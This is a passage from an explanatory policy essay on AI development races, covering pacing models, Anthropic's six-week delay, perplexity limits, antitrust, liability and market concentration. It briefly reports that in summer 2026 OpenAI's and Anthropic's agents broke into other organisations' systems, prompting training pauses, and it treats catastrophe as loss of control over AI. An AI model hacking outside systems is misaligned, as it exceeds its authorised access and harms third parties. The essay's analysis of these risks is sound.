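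If one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to give up its lead by waiting while the other catches up. Waiting is also worthwhile only if the firm is close enough to the safety level. With a 10% hazard rate and the same figures, two firms that are level would pause to let safety catch up only if that took less than about 3.2 years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and these firms would refuse to wait that long even if they trusted each other completely.

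Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing becomes possible at a hazard rate of 2% a year instead of 5%, and racing stops being stable at 6% instead of 15%.

Real developers probably don't see a danger above these thresholds. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Spread over ten years, a 10% chance is about 1% a year, which in this example leads to racing. Profit growth of 10% a year is also modest for this industry. If racing together doubled both firms' profits every year, the lower threshold would be about 35%. But a disaster in the model is anything that ends both firms' profits, so it could include an accident that led governments to shut the industry down. Executives who also care about lives would accept a slower pace at a lower risk than the firms in the model would.

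### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm may respond late because it doesn't yet know what its rival has done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with this delay, a firm that breaks an agreement to slow down by racing in secret for a year gains half a unit on its rival (1 − *g*, with *g* at 0.5). The rival starts racing too once it finds out, but by then it can't close the gap.

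Pacing holds only if firms can't hide their progress for too long, and the last column of the table gives the limit. At a hazard rate of 6% a year, the limit is about a year, and at 5.5% it is about six months. If firms can hide their progress for any length of time, racing by both also remains a Nash equilibrium, however great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress before release.

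### Three laboratories and a common rule

Gan's model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide once what share of their computing power to put into making models more capable. They always put 5% into safety research and use the rest to serve customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

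| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The unlimited rule is close to a ban, because each laboratory could use less than a thousandth of its computing power for capability research. It would reach the second milestone mainly through growth in its supply of chips, which Gan assumes doubles every six months.

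The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assumed that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research. Another assumption is that half of what the laboratories stand to gain is a prize for commercial leadership. Gan then calculated that, for the laboratories to race this hard, a year's lead over two level rivals would have to raise a laboratory's chance of winning that prize from 33% to 55%.

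These assumptions determine how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which compensates for getting the money later. A laboratory that decides for itself counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. The fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3. Most of the difference therefore comes from the contest for the prize, partly because Gan chose the contest's strength to account for whatever the other two forces could not.

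One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one laboratory alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Most of that improvement comes from the restrained laboratory itself, because Gan assigns each laboratory a third of the danger. Even if the other two had not reacted, the chance would have fallen to about 61%.

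Gan also finds that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits might lead laboratories to do more safety work, but the laboratories would offset part of the added safety by going faster. If all three raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

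In the racing version of that example, the 25% and 75% shares use all the computing power, leaving none for customers. Real developers could not do this, because they need customers' money to pay for their chips. The model counts only what laboratories have at the end of the period, so they earn nothing by serving customers during it. This probably makes the laboratories in Gan's model too willing to offset safety work by moving faster.

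### If everyone published everything

In Gan's model, laboratories would slow to the same pace as under a common rule if each published its capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, so there would be no reward for being first. Each laboratory's work would also bring dangerous models closer for all of them, so it would have to weigh the whole danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. Openness would therefore slow development, which is the opposite of what accelerationists want from it.

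Real publication is slower and less complete than this. A laboratory that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and one that withholds its best ideas still has a reason to race. Foreign rivals can read the papers too. Gan treats catastrophe mainly as a loss of control over AI, so the model also leaves out people who would use published research to build weapons.

### Where Gan's model stops working

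In the model, delay helps only because laboratories learn about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing, waiting would mean living longer with dangerous AI systems, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

The calculation also fails if the period between the two milestones is shorter than about 13 months at full speed. The danger then falls within so few months that a laboratory can reduce it by moving through them faster, and no strength of competition makes 50% research a stable choice. The calculation fails in the same way if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. It does work in a milder version with a 25% chance, where a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

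Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt the slower pace would not last, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can. The results differ mainly because Gan's laboratories choose once and never react, so nobody can punish a laboratory that breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can keep to the slower pace as long as its rival does, and race permanently if the rival cheats.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

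Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether rivals would keep to a slower pace. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a race in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

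Lifland reports a much smaller effect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing better methods on smaller models, with help from its existing models. The run that starts in January will benefit from six more weeks of research, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. This improvement makes up for about 94% of the delay.

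Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law that would begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

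| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

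A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model. The mathematician Olle Häggström still finds it hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts improving itself. Six waits would total 84 days if research stopped during each one, but research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Even the 60-day wait falls far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain.

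Moving staff may matter more. Anthropic transferred more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and other safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this slows Anthropic down and raises *g*, which makes it easier for everybody to hold back. The size of these effects depends on how long the employees stay on those projects and whether Anthropic hires replacements.

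OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits for every developer on November 22, eight days before Anthropic announced its delay, so the proposal was not a response to the delay. The earlier pauses don't show developers responding to each other's restraint either. Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It revealed this after OpenAI had disclosed its own pause, but each company had just had trouble with its own agents.

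The November delay therefore provides little evidence of whether rivals would keep to a slower pace. If Lifland is right about its effect, it gave Anthropic's competitors an opening of only a few days, too short to exploit. According to Parekh, who cites Reuters, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which weakens the claim that investors will not tolerate any delay. Investors may have approved of the caution, or they may have judged, as Lifland did, that the delay would barely set Anthropic back.

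Outsiders also can't easily tell a real delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and needed the chips for their later training. Amodei says otherwise, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators may be able to check, but its competitors must rely on his word.

### A limit based on predicting text

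A limit on capability needs a measure that rivals can trust. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads part of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The higher the probability it gives the tokens that actually follow, the lower its perplexity. Researchers usually report its logarithm. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.70 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%.

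OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity is between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's models would have taken 11 months to cross that range at the earlier rate, but would need about seven weeks at the 2026 rate. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a shared log-perplexity limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Reaching each milestone would allow developers to move to the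 next limit.

This is a ceiling on capability, so a follower can keep advancing until it catches up with the leader, as happens when the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves. Publishing the figures also helps reduce the secrecy that makes pacing fail. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, and that OpenAI hesitated before releasing them.

Measuring models' perplexity has an advantage over limiting computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the argument that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. A developer could therefore make much stronger models within a computing limit, but the models' perplexity would reveal much of the improvement.

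### What a measure has to withstand

Developers normally want to do well on tests, but under a perplexity limit they would want to do badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very strong model built never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured perplexity would be infinite, although it could still do almost everything else. An inspector would spot that trick at once, but a developer could also train a model on data that makes its predictions slightly worse without making it much less useful. To catch this, inspectors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out what it had learned.

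Perplexity measures pretraining, so it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds later. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce an AI that does research better than people. That AI could build its successors without breaking the perplexity limit. They see this as a reason to add other limits rather than reject this one. Pachocki also lists the problem among the weaknesses of his idea.

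Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 91. If the first divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 182, their averages per token are 0.70 and 0.50. A limit of 0.60 per token would stop the second model but let the first keep improving. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily create a shared test.

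The hardest problem is that developers forbidden to train a stronger model would keep discovering how to train one, just as Anthropic's researchers do during its six-week delay. If one developer left the agreement after a year, it could use a year's discoveries at once, and its rivals might not catch up in time. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on better pretraining methods. They support the perplexity limit even without that restriction, because a temporary slowdown gains time and developers could improve the standard later.

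A waiting period relies less on judging how capable a model is. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each new model. Developers could then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. An auditor can check a hash and a date much more easily than a claim about capability.

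Someone would still have to decide which models were a big enough advance for the rule to cover. The auditor would also need to know about every model a developer used internally, because the developer could otherwise do its research with an unregistered one.

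## Antitrust, liability and the number of firms

A shared waiting period or perplexity limit would be an agreement among competitors to hold back, and American antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts have two ways of deciding which agreements are harmful.

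Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, whatever the justification. If three bakeries agree to charge $5 a loaf, to bake at most 1,000 loaves a day each, or to divide a city's streets among themselves, a judge won't hear evidence that bread was too cheap. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. They ask how much an agreement harms competition, whether it also benefits buyers, and whether the firms could have achieved that benefit with a milder restriction. Under this rule, courts would probably allow three bakeries to share a laboratory that tests flour for contamination.

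Most of what AI developers might do together for safety resembles bakers sharing a flour laboratory. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists testing one another's models, reporting accidents, exchanging safety methods and pooling chips for safety work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold, which looks much more like bakers agreeing to limit how many loaves they bake.

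Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that firms cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who defended an agreement by saying that racing made them careless would be making nearly the same argument.

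Courts and officials also have reason to distrust such claims, because a pact that looks responsible can slow safety work as well as other work. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as a way to share technology, and they settled without admitting the allegation.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

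*Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers' case against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, tests how far this law reaches. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed it in a federal court in Northern California on September 18, 2026, on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have made them, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result.

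The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the staff petition in July and mostly took place on September 12, when the heads of the other companies endorsed Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that the government would need to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he saw a legal risk. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

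The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the developers' fear of AI, but he says it "could kill us all" if private agreements among these companies control safety.

None of the four companies immediately responded when the Associated Press asked for comment. Three defences seem open to them.

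- **There was no agreement.** Competitors may hold the same opinion, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to give facts that suggest an actual agreement. Amodei's essay set no speed, date or limit for anyone to accept.
- **They were petitioning the government.** Antitrust law generally doesn't punish competitors for jointly asking for a law, even one that would reduce competition. This should protect the July petition and much of the essay.
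- **Nobody lost anything.** Subscribers have to show that they received less than they would have otherwise. GPT-6 Astra had been out for 15 days when they sued, and Anthropic released another model in November.

The first defence is less secure than it may look, because an agreement need not be written or secret. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had described on a public call with analysts how prices could rise if its only rival cooperated. The FTC acted on this invitation alone, whereas Amodei's rivals publicly answered his.

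The third defence would be awkward for the companies, because they might have to argue that their public support for pacing had changed nothing.

A federal judge in California has already dismissed one antitrust claim by ChatGPT users, who alleged that Microsoft had hurt OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. But that dispute concerned a supplier and its customer, not an agreement among rivals. *Buist* was still at an early stage in early December, and news outlets had reported no ruling on its claims.

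Even a weak antitrust lawsuit can affect firms' behaviour, because plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a case can deter useful cooperation, and Anthropic asked for official guidance on the subject in 2024. A firm that doesn't want to slow down can also use the law as an excuse. Antitrust law does not stop any developer from pausing alone, and Altman's answer suggests he did not see it as the main obstacle to working together.

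### Three ways to permit cooperation

Congress could exempt certain agreements from antitrust law, regulators could say in advance which agreements they would not challenge, or the government could set the limit itself.

| Method | Who sets the pace | Protection from private lawsuits | Used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption by statute | The companies, within limits set by Congress | Yes, for whatever the statute covers | Sharing data on cyber threats, 2015 |
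| Advance guidance | The companies | No | Sharing data on cyber threats, 2014 |
| Government rule | The government | Yes, for firms that simply obey it | Approval of drugs and aircraft |

An antitrust exemption for AI companies came closest to passing before the public argument over pacing began. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By September, there was opposition from several directions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in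 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

Accounts differ on how broad an antitrust exemption the companies want. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for safety conversations, which would let engineers compare test results. Law360, however, describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, giving competitors control over the pace of the whole industry.

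Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter regulation and antitrust exemptions. A firm that feels trapped in a race could sincerely want both. But if Congress granted only the exemption, the companies would choose their own limits.

Congress could copy the milder protection it has given joint research ventures since 1984. Firms that notify the government of a venture face only single damages if they lose an antitrust case, and courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. Joint safety testing might qualify, but a pacing agreement probably would not, because the protection generally excludes promises that restrict a member's own research outside the venture. Felstead proposes new legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information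 sharing.

Guidance would be quicker than legislation. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in 2024. They were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" stating whether the department intends to challenge it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing methods leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But a business review letter states only the Justice Department's intentions, so subscribers could still sue.

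In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed a panel of antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). It asked how the law should treat AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but that guidance would help. Several experts did not trust Congress to write a good exemption, and one pointed to industries that had set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

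The Chamber chose the panel and published the answers without names or a tally, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view. One respondent objected even to the idea that ordinary law could weigh safety against lost competition, arguing that agencies have no expertise in such balancing, that the 1978 engineers' case may forbid it, and that accepting safety as an excuse would invite other excuses. Another thought the real need was regulation before release, because the developers had shown that their own incentives did not make them safe.

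A government rule avoids the balancing problem the expert raised, because a company that obeys the law is not making an agreement with its competitors. Congress, unlike an antitrust court, can also weigh deaths against subscription prices.

### Making developers pay for harm

Antitrust policy determines whether firms may agree to hold back together, but liability gives each firm a reason to be careful even without an agreement. Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on precautions that reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The precautions are worth buying because they prevent $2 billion of damage on average. The developer has no financial reason to buy them if it never pays for accidents, but if it must pay the full cost, spending $1 billion saves it $2 billion on average.

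If the developer is worth only $30 billion, it cannot lose more than that. The precautions then save it $600 million on average, and it does better by skipping them.

Compulsory insurance could solve this problem. If the law required the developer to insure against the whole $100 billion, an insurer breaking even would charge about $3 billion without the precautions and $1 billion with them. The developer would again save $2 billion, this time in premiums, by spending $1 billion on precautions. This works only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones and can pay if the accident happens. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

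The United States has used a version of this for nuclear power since 1957. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large nuclear plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. A similar pool would give AI developers an interest in one another's precautions, which competition does not give them. However, the act also caps the industry's liability, so others would bear any loss above the cap.

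Liability also depends on what a victim has to prove. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer was careless, which is hard when outsiders know little about how it trained and tested a model. A European directive adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person will need to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not carelessness. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. It mainly helps with injuries to individuals and damage to their property, which are losses a developer can usually afford.

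### Liability in a race

In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% chance of catastrophe, a firm facing a racing rival expected −36 from racing and −52 from pausing. Its expected loss from the catastrophe was the same either way, so the danger gave it no reason to stop. Liability that falls only on the responsible firm changes this. If both firms race, each has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. With liability of *L*, racing is worth −36 − 0.1*L*, which falls below the −52 from pausing once *L* exceeds 160.

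David Tan, a finance scholar, derives a threshold of this kind for a more elaborate model of two racers in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He finds a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which both rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. If each racer would lose *D* in a catastrophe, private liability eliminates this region when it reaches 2*D*, their combined loss. Each racer normally counts only its own loss.

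In the stag hunt *D* is 180, so Tan's rule would set the bill at 360, more than twice what the simpler game requires. The two models differ in timing and payoffs, so neither figure is a guide for legislators. In both, the bill has to be very large, and firms may be unable to pay it. If a firm in the stag hunt could pay at most 100, racing would be worth −46, still better than −52.

Tan also answers the objection that nobody could collect damages after human extinction. A developer cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable, and the same flaw could cause a small disaster or extinction. Fear of paying for a small disaster should make the developer more careful about both. This argument is more convincing for companies than for the states Tan also has in mind, because no court could easily make the United States or China pay.

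He combines liability with sharing the prize, for example through a "windfall clause", in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In the stag hunt, coming first is worth 20 and coming second is worth -20. If the winner gave the loser 10, liability would have to be just above 80, rather than above 160, to make pausing the better choice. OpenAI's profit cap loosely resembled this idea, but profits above the cap would have gone to its own nonprofit, so the cap didn't make losing any less bad for rivals.

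Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of extinction, will not stop the race because they leave the winner's prize intact. In a mild test of this in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but both later resumed. A much larger disaster could still change the race by leading governments to impose limits that the companies had not chosen.

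His prediction depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. That isn't true of today's market, where a firm can fall behind for a few months and still grow quickly, as Anthropic did. The assumption is more plausible for the last stage of a race to AGI, if the first system could quickly improve itself.

### Mergers, chips and a public developer

A government could also change how many firms are in the race and what resources they have. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, catastrophe is more likely when more firms divide the same resources, which is a reason to allow mergers. Extra chips can make AI safer, but only if there are few firms.

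Dziuda therefore told UChicago Harris that limiting resources is not always the right policy. She suggested combining policies that reduce the number of competitors with support for those that remain, "so that they have room to pursue both safety and new capability". The reduction would have to come first, because supporting firms while the market is still crowded would make the race more dangerous. A regulator would also need to know whether the number of firms was above or below the critical number, which nobody has measured.

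*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, reaches a similarly conditional result. In its model, competing developers divide their spending between performance and safety, and a government can change the price of computing power. When the developers are alike, raising that price makes AI safer only if performance improves faster than safety as spending on each rises. If safety improves faster, a tax on chips does more harm than good.

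They also found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as a government wants, presumably because that developer no longer has a serious rival and can afford a lot of safety work. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than the others usually helps too, but subsidising one that is only slightly more careful often increases the risk. A government that wanted to back the most responsible company would therefore need to judge accurately how much more responsible it was, and companies' safety grades depend partly on what they choose to disclose.

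In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should also slow down, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals also slow down in Gan's model, but not by much. The commitment has to be hard to reverse. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, which it dropped in 2026, did not meet that condition.

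A cautious public developer could have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that puts safety before speed can sometimes offer a safer path to AGI and lead private firms to take more care. But it would also be another competitor, so it could add to the danger if it tried hard to win.

UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an openly available language model. Apertus is a useful example of public development, but it was far smaller than the leading commercial models. It is therefore a poor test of the theory, which concerns a public project strong enough to influence the leading developers.

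Governments have used export controls to restrict chips, mainly to hold back foreign rivals rather than to make their own developers safer. No two leading developers have merged for safety reasons. The closest thing to such a merger is OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival that was close to AGI, and the company has never invoked it.

### What fewer firms would cost

American competition officials, by contrast, have favored competition. Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 2025 that "wherever there is a need for innovation, there is a need for competition." Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, the division's acting head in April 2026, wanted the United States to be "a giant in the AI space globally" without unlawful collaboration between companies.

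Customers would be the first to lose if the number of firms fell. Anthropic's lower prices and discounts saved its customers money in 2026, and a company without close rivals would have had less reason to offer them. Higher prices might slow the spread of AI a little, but they would give the remaining firm more money to spend on stronger models.

Having fewer firms would also give more power to people who already have a lot of it. When Anthropic refused the defence department's terms, the department turned to OpenAI. Whether or not that was a good outcome, if there were only one developer, it could refuse any government and leave it without another supplier. It could also accept terms that a competitor's staff would have protested against.

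There is also a safety argument against having a single developer. OpenAI and Anthropic could look for faults in each other's models because each had built its own. A rival also has good reason to publicise a danger that the maker would rather keep quiet. With only one developer, a flaw it missed might spread to every hospital, bank and government office that used AI.

Officials would find it harder to act against an AI company if its customers had no alternative. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could move their work to another company's model. If everyone had depended on Claude, the order would have stopped that work throughout the economy, and the department might not have dared to issue it.
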